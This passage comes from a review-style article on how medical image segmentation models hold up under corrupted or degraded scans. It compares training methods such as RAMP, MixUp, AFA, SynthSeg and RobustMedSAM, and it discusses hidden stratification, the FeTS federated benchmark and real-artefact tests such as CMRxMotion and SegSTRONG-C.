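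Small structures do not always fare worse, though. In the head and neck study, larger lesions tended to lose more Dice under spike noise. The researchers suggest that noise has more room to break up the outline of a larger lesion. It could also be that small lesions often scored poorly to begin with and so had less to lose.

### Thirty-two hospitals

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge is the largest test of average performance across hospitals. Its organisers sent 41 brain tumour models to 32 institutions on six continents, which ran them on 2,625 patients' MRI scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, report that the best model's median Dice was above 0.9 at most institutions, compared with about 0.83 between human experts. Yet some institutions had clearly lower scores, and even institutions with high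 medians had individual patients whose segmentations failed.

Each patient's score was itself an average over three regions: the whole tumour, its core and the part that takes up contrast agent. A patient with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0 gets 0.62, which looks like a moderately poor outline even though one region was missed completely.

In a doctoral thesis on the challenge, *Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Algorithms in the Context of Federated Data* (2025), Zenk measures average performance at each institution by the median Dice score and worst-case performance by the 10th percentile. A low median or a large gap between the two indicates a lack of robustness. Zenk concludes that the models performed well on average but lacked worst-case robustness at 13 of the 32 institutions. That count depends on how large a gap one accepts.

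The 10th percentile is a fairly lenient measure of the worst case. In the example with 5 per cent collapsed masks, it is 0.88, so that model would show no gap. It is also uncertain at a small institution, because with 30 patients it depends on about three of them. The count of 13 institutions may therefore include some with a few unlucky cases and omit others with rare but complete failures.

Choosing another leading model would not have helped much, because the best models scored similarly within each institution and their scores fell at the same institutions. Failures also occurred at institutions that had contributed other patients to the training data. This points to difficulties in particular scans as well as differences between hospitals.

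Several institutions shared their scans after the challenge, so the organisers could inspect some of the worst cases, and they found three common errors. Models labelled bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour, missed small tumour spots separate from the main one, and marked seemingly random parts of an unclear tumour core as dead tissue. None of these is an image corruption, but poor image quality may still have caused failures at the institutions that didn't share scans, where the organisers knew little about the scanners or the patients. FeTS is good evidence that a high average can coexist with failures at many hospitals, but it provides little evidence about how many of those failures were due to corruption.

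In a smaller experiment, *MedFL-Stress*, Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026) isolated the effect of image appearance by turning one brain tumour dataset into four simulated hospitals. The first had unchanged images, the second had altered contrast, the third had shifted and rescaled brightness, and the fourth had added noise and blur. They divided 314 patients among the hospitals for training and tested on slices from 55 other patients, prepared in the same four ways.

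| Training | Mean Dice | Best hospital | Weakest hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 0.659 | 0.678 | 0.622 |
| Federated averaging | 0.640 | 0.676 | 0.592 |

In federated averaging, each hospital trains on its own patients and shares only the network's weights, which a central server combines. This lowers the mean score by 0.019, but the weakest hospital loses 0.030 while the best loses almost nothing. Scores already differed by about 0.06 between hospitals when one network trained on all the data, so the changes in appearance account for most of the spread. The losses are moderate rather than collapses, and each result comes from a single training run.

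How the average is weighted also matters. If one hospital has 400 patients with a mean of 0.92 and another has 20 patients with a mean of 0.60, the mean over patients is 0.90 and the mean over hospitals is 0.76. The FeTS ranking gave each institution equal weight so that large institutions would not dominate the result.

### Subgroups that nobody recorded

The general name for this problem is hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) defines it as the presence of unrecognised subsets of cases that affect a model's training, performance or clinical results. It found differences in performance of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets. Those results concern models that classify images, but the arithmetic applies equally to segmentation. If the test set consists of groups with shares π₁, π₂ and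 so on, and mean scores m₁, m₂ and so on, then:

Mean = π₁ · m₁ + π₂ · m₂ + …

Dice ranges from 0 to 1, so a group of patients can't change the overall mean by more than its share of all patients. If 2 per cent of patients have metal implants and their mean Dice falls from 0.90 to 0, the overall mean falls by only 0.018. The *nnFoundation* paper reports an average improvement over nnU-Net of about that size for its best network. A new model could therefore fail on every patient with an implant and still match the old model's average if it did slightly better on everyone else.

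When the hospital has recorded the relevant feature, researchers can calculate a separate score for each group, as Mangesius and colleagues did for slice thickness. Among scans without contrast agent, the mean error in the midbrain's area was 5.2 per cent with 1.2 mm slices and 2.2 per cent with 1 mm slices. The Dice scores were close, at 0.938 and 0.954, even though the error was more than twice as large with the thicker slices. The 1 mm group contained only ten scans, but the difference was statistically significant.

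Many important features are not recorded. In the same study, one patient had an enlarged artery pressing against the pons, and the network marked part of the artery as brain tissue. No training scan contained this combination. The lowest Dice score for the pons in the test set was 0.901, so this patient scored at least that despite the error. The researchers found the error by looking at unusual cases, since neither the mean nor the minimum score would have revealed it.

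*Beyond Metadata* (2026) says that failures are often concentrated in technical, anatomical or demographic subsets that do not match the information developers have. For example, a hospital's database normally contains a patient's age and the scanner model, but it may not mention that the patient coughed during the scan, which can corrupt the image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also emphasises characteristics of the image signal that clinical logs omit.

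The 2019 paper proposed three ways to find such groups: adding more detailed labels to the test data, looking for patterns among the errors, or using an algorithm to group similar cases. Adding labels works only for characteristics that somebody thinks of beforehand. Algorithms can find unexpected groups, but they often compare images by the features inside a trained network, and training encourages the network to ignore irrelevant differences in how the image was made. As the chest X-ray paper points out, the features may therefore no longer contain the difference that would identify the group. Simulated corruption avoids this problem for the artefacts it includes, because the researchers know which images they damaged and how.

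### What averages are good for

The mean is still useful, mainly because it varies little from one test to the next. In the example with 5 per cent failures, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.17, so the standard error of the mean in a test of 100 patients is about 0.017. Repeated tests of that size would usually give means between 0.81 and 0.87.

When failures are rare, the minimum score varies much more between test groups than the mean does. Suppose two identical models each score 0.88 on 99 per cent of patients and 0.08 on the rest, and two teams test one model each on different groups of 100 patients. There is a 46 per cent chance that exactly one team encounters a failure, which gives one model a minimum of 0.88 and the other 0.08. If that team encounters only one failure, the means differ by just 0.008. The mean is therefore the safer guide for choosing between two methods here,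 but both teams need more patients to estimate how often segmentation will fail.

The worst group's mean is usually less erratic than the worst patient's score because it averages over many patients, but it can still be noisier than the overall mean. Naseer and colleagues measured this variation by training four federated methods with five different random seeds. For plain federated averaging, the 95 per cent confidence interval was ±0.015 for the mean Dice and ±0.018 for the weakest hospital's Dice. For FedBN, which keeps some of the network's settings separate at each hospital, the intervals were ±0.017 and ±0.033.

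The two measures also ranked the four methods in the same order, both in this experiment and in an earlier one with more training data, so a developer who looked only at the mean would have chosen the same method. Reporting the result for the weakest hospital doesn't always change the choice, but it still shows how well the chosen method works there.

Some low scores also come from mistakes in the reference masks. The FeTS organisers inspected the references of 1,201 patients from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 of them, or 10.4 per cent. Some masks were empty or extremely noisy, and in 43 patients annotators had labelled blood as tumour. Zenk and colleagues sorted the patients by a leading model's Dice score and found 54.4 per cent of the faulty references in the lowest fifth. About 28 per cent of the patients in that fifth had a faulty reference, compared with 6 per cent of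 the rest. Many apparent failures were therefore at least partly the annotators' errors, and ranking models by their few worst patients could easily have rewarded a model for reproducing those errors. Excluding the 125 patients made little difference to the overall results.

Faulty references can also make a model look better than it is. Many of the FeTS institutions made their reference masks by having experts correct the combined output of three existing types of segmentation network, one of them nnU-Net. If the experts overlooked an error and the tested model made the same one, the error was counted as correct and would not show up in the model's mean or lowest score.

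## Can training prevent collapse, and what does it cost?

Developers can prepare a segmentation model for bad scans by corrupting some of its training images and leaving the reference masks unchanged. The network then learns to draw the same outline on a worse image. This is a form of augmentation, or training on randomly altered images. It can prevent many collapses, but in the most severe test so far, the network that performed best on corrupted scans had the lowest score on clean ones.

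### Training on damaged scans

Kang and colleagues call their training method RAMP, short for Robustness via Augmented Multi-corruption Pipeline. It alters each training scan in three stages:

1. Spatial changes: the program flips the scan along each of its three axes with a probability of 0.5, and slightly deforms it with a probability of 0.15.
2. Intensity changes: five operations alter brightness, contrast and sharpness, each with its own probability between 0.30 and 0.45.
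3. Corruptions: with a probability of 0.85, the program picks two, three or four of 13 corruption types and applies them one after another.

If A stands for the spatial changes, B for the intensity changes and c₁ to c_k for the corruptions, a scan x and its mask y become:

x′ = c_k( … c₁( B( A(x) ) ) ),  y′ = A(y)

Only the spatial changes affect the mask. The strength of each corruption varies at random within a range. Gaussian noise, for example, has a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.20 on the intensity scale from 0 to 1.

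The researchers trained networks to outline the liver, spleen, kidneys, heart and colon, using scans of 859 patients from TotalSegmentator, a public collection of CT scans. They used 184 other patients to choose the best version of each network, then tested it on another 185, with 65 corruption settings each, and on AbdomenCT-1K. They compared RAMP with standard nnU-Net training and three other recipes, one focused on intensity changes, one on geometric changes and one on a selection of artefacts.

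| Dataset | Training | Clean | Mean corrupted | Gap | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-organ | nnU-Net | 0.874 | 0.610 | 0.264 | 0.001 |
| Five-organ | Intensity | 0.864 | 0.662 | 0.202 | 0.086 |
| Five-organ | Geometric | 0.902 | 0.481 | 0.422 | 0.000 |
| Five-organ | Artefact | 0.889 | 0.553 | 0.336 | 0.000 |
| Five-organ | RAMP | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.064 | 0.439 |
| AbdomenCT-1K | nnU-Net | 0.923 | 0.633 | 0.290 | 0.000 |
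| AbdomenCT-1K | Intensity | 0.865 | 0.620 | 0.244 | 0.016 |
| AbdomenCT-1K | Geometric | 0.925 | 0.453 | 0.471 | 0.000 |
| AbdomenCT-1K | Artefact | 0.929 | 0.521 | 0.408 | 0.000 |
| AbdomenCT-1K | RAMP | 0.859 | 0.789 | 0.070 | 0.382 |

RAMP has the highest mean score on corrupted images in both datasets and is the only training recipe with a worst-case score well above zero. The improvement is large under either of the paper's two definitions of worst-case Dice, although a mask that scores 0.4 is still poor.

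Oddly, the artefact recipe did worse on corrupted scans than plain nnU-Net. Standard nnU-Net training already includes some noise, blur, low resolution and contrast changes. If the artefact and geometric recipes replaced these defaults instead of adding to them, their networks had less exposure to noise during training than the baseline.

### Which corruptions and organs benefit

On the five-organ set, RAMP did better than all the other recipes on six corruption types and worse than the best of them on seven:

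| Corruption | Best other recipe | RAMP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.293 | 0.702 | +0.409 |
| Compound | 0.379 | 0.669 | +0.290 |
| Stripes | 0.582 | 0.770 | +0.188 |
| Bias field | 0.621 | 0.760 | +0.139 |
| Rician-like noise | 0.554 | 0.649 | +0.095 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.610 | 0.700 | +0.090 |
| Intensity shift | 0.788 | 0.766 | −0.022 |
| Contrast reduction | 0.830 | 0.800 | −0.030 |
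| Ghosting | 0.838 | 0.798 | −0.040 |
| Downsampling | 0.870 | 0.807 | −0.063 |
| Motion blur | 0.876 | 0.797 | −0.079 |
| Speckle noise | 0.877 | 0.791 | −0.086 |
| Blur | 0.863 | 0.776 | −0.087 |

RAMP's six gains are on the corruptions that harm the other networks most. On the other seven, it stays within 0.05 of its own clean score and loses mainly because that clean score is lower than the other networks'. A hospital whose bad scans are mostly blurred would therefore do better with another training method. Even at the three highest severity levels, RAMP was best in only 21 of 39 settings on the five-organ set and 23 of 39 on AbdomenCT-1K.

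The "best other recipe" column combines four networks, so no single network achieves all its scores. Its mean is 0.691, still 0.062 below RAMP's. Excluding salt-and-pepper noise, which simple filtering could largely remove without retraining, roughly halves RAMP's lead to 0.033.

RAMP also protects some organs better than others. It protected the heart well, with a clean score of 0.897, a mean corrupted score of 0.861 and a worst case of 0.745. For the spleen, the three scores were 0.823, 0.711 and 0.217, so most of the mask was still wrong in the worst conditions. The spleen's worst case on AbdomenCT-1K was similarly low. Kang and colleagues suggest that organs which are smaller or more sensitive to appearance changes remain vulnerable. The colon had the second-smallest gap of the five organs, 0.044, but its clean score was only 0.617.

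### Where the clean accuracy goes

RAMP's mean Dice is 0.058 lower than nnU-Net's on clean five-organ scans and 0.143 higher on corrupted ones. By mean Dice alone, RAMP is the better choice only if more than about 29 per cent of a hospital's scans are as corrupted as the test images. AbdomenCT-1K gives the same percentage. This threshold is only a rough guide because the mean can hide complete failures.

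To find the source of the clean loss, the researchers trained networks with only some of RAMP's stages and measured their clean Dice:

| Changes used in training | Five-organ | AbdomenCT-1K |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Intensity | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Spatial | 0.908 | 0.937 |
| Corruptions | 0.886 | 0.938 |
| Spatial and intensity | 0.890 | 0.920 |
| Intensity and corruptions | 0.878 | 0.930 |
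| All three (RAMP) | 0.786 | 0.868 |

They attribute the loss mainly to the corruptions, but on the five-organ set, intensity changes and corruptions together account for only 0.060 of it, and adding the spatial changes accounts for another 0.092. The flips may be responsible, because they put the liver on the left in half of the training scans. The network then can't rely on an organ's position when the corruptions have also made its texture unreliable. If RAMP handles corrupted scans as well without the spatial stage, more than half of its loss on clean scans is avoidable, but the experiment did not test corrupted scans.

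The same is true of the experiments that varied the amount of corruption. With exactly one corruption per altered image, the clean score on the five-organ set was 0.857. It fell to 0.833 with two, 0.756 with three and 0.733 with four. The usual random mix of two to four gave 0.804. Applying the corruptions to 30 per cent of the images instead of 85 per cent raised the clean score from 0.804 to 0.854. On AbdomenCT-1K the same change lowered it slightly, from 0.897 to 0.890.

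RAMP's settings leave very few clean images in training. Only 15 per cent of images skip the corruptions, and most of these undergo at least one intensity change. Multiplying the probabilities shows that only about one image in 80 keeps its original brightness values. With so few clean training images, a lower score on clean scans is unsurprising.

The size of the loss on clean scans is also uncertain. On the five-organ set, the baseline scores 0.874 in the main comparison and 0.938 in the ablation, although both use the same 185 patients. RAMP scores 0.816 in the main comparison, 0.786 in the ablation and 0.804 in a third experiment. The loss is therefore 0.058 in the main comparison and 0.152 in the ablation. For AbdomenCT-1K, the choice of organs may explain part of the discrepancy. The paper describes its average as covering the liver, spleen and kidneys, but the main RAMP score of 0.859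 is exactly the average for the liver and spleen. The choice of organs can't explain the difference on the five-organ set.

### Practising for the test

RAMP was trained on all 13 corruption types in the test, at overlapping strengths. For Gaussian noise, four of the five test levels fall within the training range. The other networks were trained on fewer of these corruptions, so this overlap may explain part of RAMP's lead. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions in their own benchmark for this reason.

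Kang and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding one family of corruptions from training and then testing on it. They did this for eight families, and the scores ranged from 0.781 to 0.818 on the five-organ set and from 0.871 to 0.896 on AbdomenCT-1K. They conclude that RAMP makes models tolerant of bad images in general.

These scores are implausibly high. The network that never trained on Rician-like noise scored 0.816 on it, while full RAMP, which did train on it, scored 0.649. For compound corruption the scores were 0.818 and 0.669, and for salt-and-pepper noise 0.785 and 0.702. The network without the relevant training did better in six of the eight corruption families. It is hard to see how omitting that training could help so much, and the scores without it are all close to RAMP's scores on clean scans. The researchers may have used milder corruption here or reported scores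 on clean scans. Whatever the reason, the two sets of results are not comparable, and they don't show that RAMP copes with unfamiliar corruptions.

Even a corrected version of this test would be lenient for some corruption families, because the network would still train on similar corruptions. A network that never trains on Rician-like noise still trains on Gaussian noise, which looks almost the same in bright tissue, and one that never trains on the compound corruption still trains on its three components.

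A study of microscope slides had better controls. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) pasted real slide artefacts onto the training images of a network that separates breast tumours from surrounding tissue, then tested it on severe artefacts excluded from training. The method improved the average Dice score in three training runs and did better than erasing areas of the same shape or covering similar amounts of the image with clean tissue. The network therefore seems to benefit from seeing what artefacts look like, not only from practice with missing tissue. However, the test images were also composites, so results might differ on naturally damaged slides.

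### Training without imitating the artefacts

Networks can also become more robust through training on images that don't resemble any real artefact. Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, added two such methods to nnU-Net. The first, MixUp, blends two training scans and their masks in the same proportion:

x_mix = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂,  y_mix = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

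If λ is 0.7 and a pixel belongs to the heart only in the first scan, the network should give it a heart probability of 0.7. The second method, Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation (AFA), adds a wave pattern of random frequency to the image and leaves the mask unchanged.

The researchers tested the networks on MRI scans of the heart and prostate with 14 transformations at five severity levels. They did not train the networks on these transformations, but nnU-Net's default augmentations overlap with some of them, such as rotation and changes in contrast. AFA's waves also resemble the stripes from a spike in k-space, which is another of the 14 transformations.

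| Training | Heart, clean | Heart, transformed | Prostate, clean | Prostate, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.891 | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.705 |
| nnU-Net defaults | 0.925 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.730 |
| Defaults and MixUp | 0.924 | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.758 |
| Defaults and AFA | 0.920 | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.760 |
| Defaults and both | 0.921 | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.770 |

With both methods, the gap for the heart shrank from 0.124 to 0.059. The clean score fell by 0.004 for the heart, which was not statistically significant, and rose by 0.004 for the prostate. The gains were larger at the higher severity levels. Vaish and colleagues give no worst-case score or count of collapses, but the spread of the scores suggests fewer very bad masks. For the left ventricle, the standard deviation on transformed scans fell from 0.244 to 0.140 while the mean rose from 0.785 to 0.855. The main drawback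 is that AFA doubles the computation in training and needs 62 per cent more memory.

The study also found that the training that helps with simulated corruption can differ from the training that helps with scans from other hospitals. CutMix, which replaces patches of one scan with patches from another, slightly lowered the score on transformed prostate scans, from 0.730 to 0.718. On real prostate scans from a separate dataset, it raised the score from 0.705 to 0.772, while MixUp and AFA together raised it only to 0.732. Using all three gave 0.775 on the transformed scans and 0.771 on the separate dataset, so the methods don't interfere with each other.

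Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, went further and trained a brain segmentation network without any real images. Their program starts from a mask that labels every tissue in the head. It deforms the mask, picks a random mean brightness μ_k and spread σ_k for each tissue k, and draws each voxel's value from the distribution for its tissue:

μ_k ~ U(0, 255),  σ_k ~ U(0, 35),  G(x) ~ N(μ_k, σ_k²)

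U is a uniform distribution and N is a normal distribution. The program then adds a bias field and imitates thick slices by blurring and downsampling the image in a random direction. White matter may be nearly black in one training image and the brightest tissue in the next, so the network has to use the shape and arrangement of the structures instead of any particular contrast.

On scans like those used to train conventional networks, SynthSeg had a Dice score of 0.88 and nnU-Net 0.91. On four other collections of the same type of MRI scan, SynthSeg scored between 0.84 and 0.88 and nnU-Net between 0.81 and 0.84. SynthSeg also segmented other types of MRI and CT without retraining, scoring 0.76 on CT. Its average Dice fell by only 0.038 when the spacing between slices grew from 1 to 7 mm.

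When Billot and colleagues retrained SynthSeg for each test set on more realistic synthetic images, matched to that set's contrast and resolution, the average Dice fell by 0.026. A wide enough range of training images may therefore matter more than exact imitation of hospital artefacts. SynthSeg's tests covered contrast and resolution but not extreme noise or severe motion, so they provide little direct evidence about collapse.

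### A robust decoder for SAM

A third approach keeps most of an already trained network fixed. *RobustMedSAM* combines parts of two SAM-type models. Its encoder, which turns the image into features, comes from MedSAM. Its decoder, which turns the features and the user's prompt into a mask, comes from RobustSAM, a version of SAM trained on corrupted photographs. The researchers froze the encoder and trained only the decoder, using 35 medical datasets and 12 corruption types.

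In each training step, the network processes a clean image and a damaged copy of it. The quantity that the training minimises is:

L = L_seg(damaged mask, reference) + 100 · MSE(F_d, F_c) + 2 · MSE(t_d, t_c)

L_seg measures the errors in the mask for the damaged image. F and t are two sets of the decoder's internal signals, d and c stand for the damaged and clean images, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The last two terms train the decoder to respond similarly to both images.

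With three points as a prompt, the mean Dice on corrupted images from six datasets was 0.719 for RobustMedSAM, 0.632 for RobustSAM and 0.613 for SAM. But SAM scored only 0.621 on the clean images, so corruption lowered its score by just 0.008. Most of RobustMedSAM's gain of 0.106 over SAM therefore can't come from repairing the effects of corruption. It probably comes from training on medical images, which SAM never had. Motion in prostate MRI is an exception, because it lowered SAM's score from 0.639 to 0.453. RobustMedSAM scored 0.779 on the prostate images with motion.

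RobustMedSAM scored 0.620 on clean images, 0.099 lower than the 0.719 it scored on damaged ones. Its clean score was lower in all six datasets. On one set of skin photographs, for example, it scored 0.809 on clean images and 0.911 on corrupted ones. The researchers describe this as robustness without a loss of clean accuracy, because 0.620 matches SAM's score. There is no loss relative to SAM, but a network that scores 0.719 on damaged images should do at least as well on undamaged ones.

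The most likely cause is that L_seg includes only the mask for the damaged image, so the decoder never receives a direct penalty for a bad mask on a clean one. A variant that also adjusted a small part of the encoder supports this explanation. Its score on clean images fell to 0.470, while its score on damaged images was 0.710. But images with a change in brightness, which can look almost clean, averaged 0.729, so the researchers may also have processed the clean images differently. Adding the clean mask to L_seg would be an easy way to test whether its absence is the whole cause.

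RobustMedSAM's advantage nearly disappears when the user marks the structure with a box instead of points. With boxes, mean Dice on corrupted images was 0.804 for RobustMedSAM and 0.801 for MedSAM, and MedSAM had the higher IoU (0.723 compared with 0.706). With points, MedSAM scored only about 0.20 even on clean images, because its developers trained it with boxes. The near-tie in Dice depends on one microscopy dataset, where RobustMedSAM scored 0.505 and MedSAM 0.244. On the other five datasets, MedSAM averaged 0.891 and RobustMedSAM 0.851. A user who can draw boxes therefore has little reason to switch to RobustMedSAM, except for microscopy.

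The RobustMedSAM paper acknowledges that it does not include a version of MedSAM trained on corrupted images. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of RobustMedSAM's performance comes from combining two models and how much comes from training on corrupted images.

### When one scan is unreadable

No training can recover anatomy that a scan no longer contains, but a network may be able to use other scans of the same patient. *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference* tested this on 206 stroke patients, each with four types of MRI scan. The task was to outline stroke lesions and white matter hyperintensities, bright areas caused by disease of the small blood vessels. The two look alike on most scans, and scores were low even on clean images.

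In training, the program selected up to three of a patient's four scans, then removed some of them and ruined others, for example with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was three times the whole intensity range. At least one scan always stayed clean. The researchers' own network has a separate encoder for each type of scan and a router that combines the features F_i:

F = Σ_i w_i · F_i

The weights w_i sum to 1 and can vary by location in the brain. Training also penalizes the router for giving weight to a ruined scan.

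A test on 62 patients covered all 15 combinations of usable scans. When the network with the router was told that the other scans were missing, its mean Dice was 0.502. When those scans were present but full of noise, and the network was not told, its mean Dice was only 0.002 lower. The same change lowered Dice by 0.020 for an ordinary U-Net and by 0.023 for an older network that averages the features. All three networks had trained on ruined scans, so the comparison shows the benefit of the router but not of the corruption training.

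The router works by ignoring the ruined scan, so the information in that scan is still lost. FLAIR was the most useful of the four scan types. With all four scans intact, the router network scored 0.566. With noise in place of the FLAIR scan, it scored 0.495, almost the same as with no FLAIR scan (0.497). When a bias field corrupted the FLAIR scan instead, the router continued to use the FLAIR features where they were less affected.

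Training on corrupted scans barely lowered this network's score on clean scans, which was 0.567 without such training. However, the researchers trained each network only once and chose the final version differently in the two experiments, so the true drop could be somewhat larger. The approach also needs several scans of the same anatomy, so if a patient's only CT scan is ruined, the network has no other image to use.

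### Is lower clean accuracy a necessary price?

There is no obvious reason why training on severely corrupted scans should lower accuracy on clean ones. Severe corruption is visible, so a large enough network could learn to process noisy and clean scans differently. Adversarial perturbations are much harder to tell apart from clean images, and training against them usually lowers clean accuracy, though not always. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes earlier work on X-rays in which a method called RobustAugMix improved both robustness and clean accuracy, with some loss of protection against attacks.

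The segmentation results also suggest that robustness does not require a fixed loss of accuracy on clean scans. In the heart and prostate study, nnU-Net's default augmentations raised scores on both clean and transformed scans, and adding MixUp and AFA improved the transformed scores further with almost no loss on clean scans. SynthSeg lost 0.03 on familiar scans, but it was trained without real images, so the loss may have little to do with robustness.

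RAMP is the main evidence for a trade-off, but its loss could easily come from its settings: random flips along every axis, up to four corruptions at once and hardly any clean images. Its test was also much harsher than the heart and prostate study's. Plain nnU-Net fell to 0.610 in RAMP's test and to 0.801 and 0.730 in the other study. A method that avoids such a loss under moderate corruption might not prevent collapse under severe corruption, and neither team tested the other's method.

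The most useful next experiment would therefore be to run the milder versions of RAMP, and nnU-Net with MixUp and AFA, through all 65 corruption settings. If one of them matched RAMP's worst-case score without performing worse on clean scans, tuning could avoid the trade-off. Until then, a hospital could keep two networks, using ordinary nnU-Net for good scans and RAMP for noisy or streaked ones, if it can reliably tell them apart.

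## Do simulated corruptions predict failure on really degraded scans?

A hospital will use a model on scans degraded by its own machines and patients. Simulated corruptions can only approximate this degradation, and very few medical experiments have tested how accurate the approximation is.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would come from scanning the same patient twice, once cleanly and once with a real artefact. Researchers would run the model on both scans, then simulate the artefact on the clean scan and run the model again. If the simulated artefact lowers the Dice score by 0.10 and the real one lowers it by 0.11, the simulation works for that patient and that artefact.

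Researchers could also test several models on simulated corruptions and on naturally poor scans, and check whether the models rank in the same order. This doesn't require paired scans, but someone has to outline the target structures in the poor scans. A simulation can rank the models correctly and still misjudge how much their scores fall. It is then good enough for choosing a model, but not for deciding which scans the model may be used on. For example, if two models' scores fall by 0.30 and 0.20 under simulated motion but by 0.06 and 0.04 under real motion, the simulation gets the order right but overstates the loss fivefold.

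*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* found a strong correlation between average performance on synthetic and real corruptions in street scenes. There seems to be no equivalent study for medical segmentation, although several experiments include parts of one.

### Hearts scanned during bad breath-holds

Patients normally hold their breath during a heart MRI, but those with heart failure often can't. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes the CMRxMotion challenge, for which 40 healthy volunteers had four scans each in one session: one while holding their breath as instructed, one while holding it for half the time, one while breathing freely, and one while breathing heavily. The organisers kept the images from each scan that showed the heart at its fullest and emptiest, 320 in all, and two radiologists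 graded the motion in each image as mild, intermediate or severe.

The organisers chose this design over searching a hospital archive for bad scans. Such a search takes a lot of work, and data rules often restrict it. Archived scans also differ in scanner, protocol and disease, so a low score could have many causes. In this design, the scanner and protocol stayed the same.

Teams trained their networks on 20 volunteers and the organisers tested them on 15 others. The networks had to outline the two ventricles and the heart muscle around the left one. These are the mean Dice scores of the five leading entries on mild and severe motion:

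| Entry | Left ventricle | Heart muscle | Right ventricle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-SVCC | 0.946 → 0.918 | 0.878 → 0.831 | 0.931 → 0.873 |
| Med-Air | 0.945 → 0.910 | 0.881 → 0.829 | 0.932 → 0.880 |
| CMR.Love.LHND | 0.942 → 0.912 | 0.876 → 0.821 | 0.935 → 0.876 |
| Tewodrosw | 0.944 → 0.916 | 0.877 → 0.831 | 0.922 → 0.885 |
| OpenGTN | 0.931 → 0.907 | 0.870 → 0.817 | 0.924 → 0.890 |

The losses are far smaller than the 0.264 that nnU-Net lost in Kang and colleagues' simulated CT test. But the teams' training data included real motion, from deliberately bad scans of 20 volunteers, so the difference doesn't prove that simulated corruptions exaggerate the losses on real scans.

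Small losses in Dice can still matter. For UA-SVCC, the average error in the volume of the full right ventricle rose from 6.7 ml with mild motion to 12.7 ml with intermediate motion and 22.1 ml with severe motion. The error in the left ventricle's volume roughly doubled, from 4.5 to 9.6 ml, but the error in muscle mass did not grow.

Results for the right ventricle hint that training on simulated motion prepares a network for real motion. Tewodrosw and OpenGTN both added motion artefacts, simulated through k-space, to their training images. Of the five teams, they had the two lowest right ventricle scores on mild scans but the two highest on severe ones. Both also trained on heart scans from other collections, which may have helped. However, OpenGTN had the lowest score of all for the heart muscle under severe motion, and a lower-ranked team, ML-Labs, simulated motion too but averaged only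 0.842 for the right ventricle. Tewodrosw tried three strengths of simulated motion and found the middle one best, because the heaviest distorted the images too much.

The scores for severe images need some caution. Wang and colleagues report these scores, but they also say that annotators drew reference masks only for images with mild or intermediate motion, and that the evaluation left out severe images for lack of a reliable reference. The severe scores seem not to have counted towards the ranking. UA-SVCC's overall scores of 0.939, 0.874 and 0.922 lie almost exactly halfway between its mild and intermediate scores for all three structures, and including the lower severe scores would have reduced them. If annotators later outlined only the severe images they could make sense of, the published scores for severe images are probably too favourable.

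The comparison with human experts has a similar weakness. On severe images, a second expert agreed with the reference at 0.930 for the right ventricle, well above any network, and the organisers conclude that people handle severe motion better. But the expert's mean absolute error and root-mean-square error for the left ventricle's full volume are both 0.71 ml. These two measures are equal only if every error has the same size, and they also match for the right ventricle's volume and for muscle mass. The simplest explanation is that the comparison included only one severe scan of a full heart.

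CMRxMotion therefore shows that real motion lowers scores, but not whether simulated motion would have predicted the size of the drop. The organisers did not add simulated motion to the volunteers' good scans for comparison with the bad ones. The volunteers were also healthy and aged 19 to 48, whereas a patient who can't hold a breath may have an unusually shaped heart as well.

### Replaying a robot's movements

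A volunteer's heart is never in quite the same place twice, so each scan needs its own reference mask, but a surgical robot can repeat its movements. In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) steered the arms of a da Vinci robot in front of animal tissue, recorded the movements, and replayed them with smoke from a fog machine, fake blood, the camera's light turned down, or different tissue in the background. They made the reference masks from a replay of each movement against a black background, so that smoke or blood could not hide the instruments from the annotators.

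The researchers trained networks on clean video with ordinary augmentation and tested them on three other recordings. They also tested SAM 3, the latest Segment Anything Model, with points or a text description as the prompt. The mean Dice scores were:

| Network | Clean | New background | Blood | Smoke | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.970 | 0.945 | 0.752 | 0.884 | 0.678 |
| UNet++ | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
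| Mask2Former | 0.958 | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.867 | 0.741 |
| SAM 3, points | 0.900 | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.576 |
| SAM 3, text | 0.613 | 0.445 | 0.512 | 0.405 | 0.002 |

These results with physical damage confirm one of the main lessons of simulated tests, that models with equal scores on clean images can score differently on degraded ones. nnU-Net and UNet++, a U-Net with denser internal connections, tie on clean video but differ by 0.18 when there is blood. SAM 3 with a text prompt fails almost completely in dim light.

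The experiment also measured how well simulated damage can replace real damage in training. The researchers drew red ellipses for blood, blended in computer-generated clouds for smoke, and lowered brightness and contrast. They compared networks trained this way with networks trained on the physically degraded recordings:

| Network | Test condition | Ordinary training | Simulated damage added | Trained on real damage |
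|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | Blood | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| UNet++ | Smoke | 0.866 | 0.942 | 0.966 |
| UNet++ | Dim light | 0.782 | 0.850 | 0.940 |
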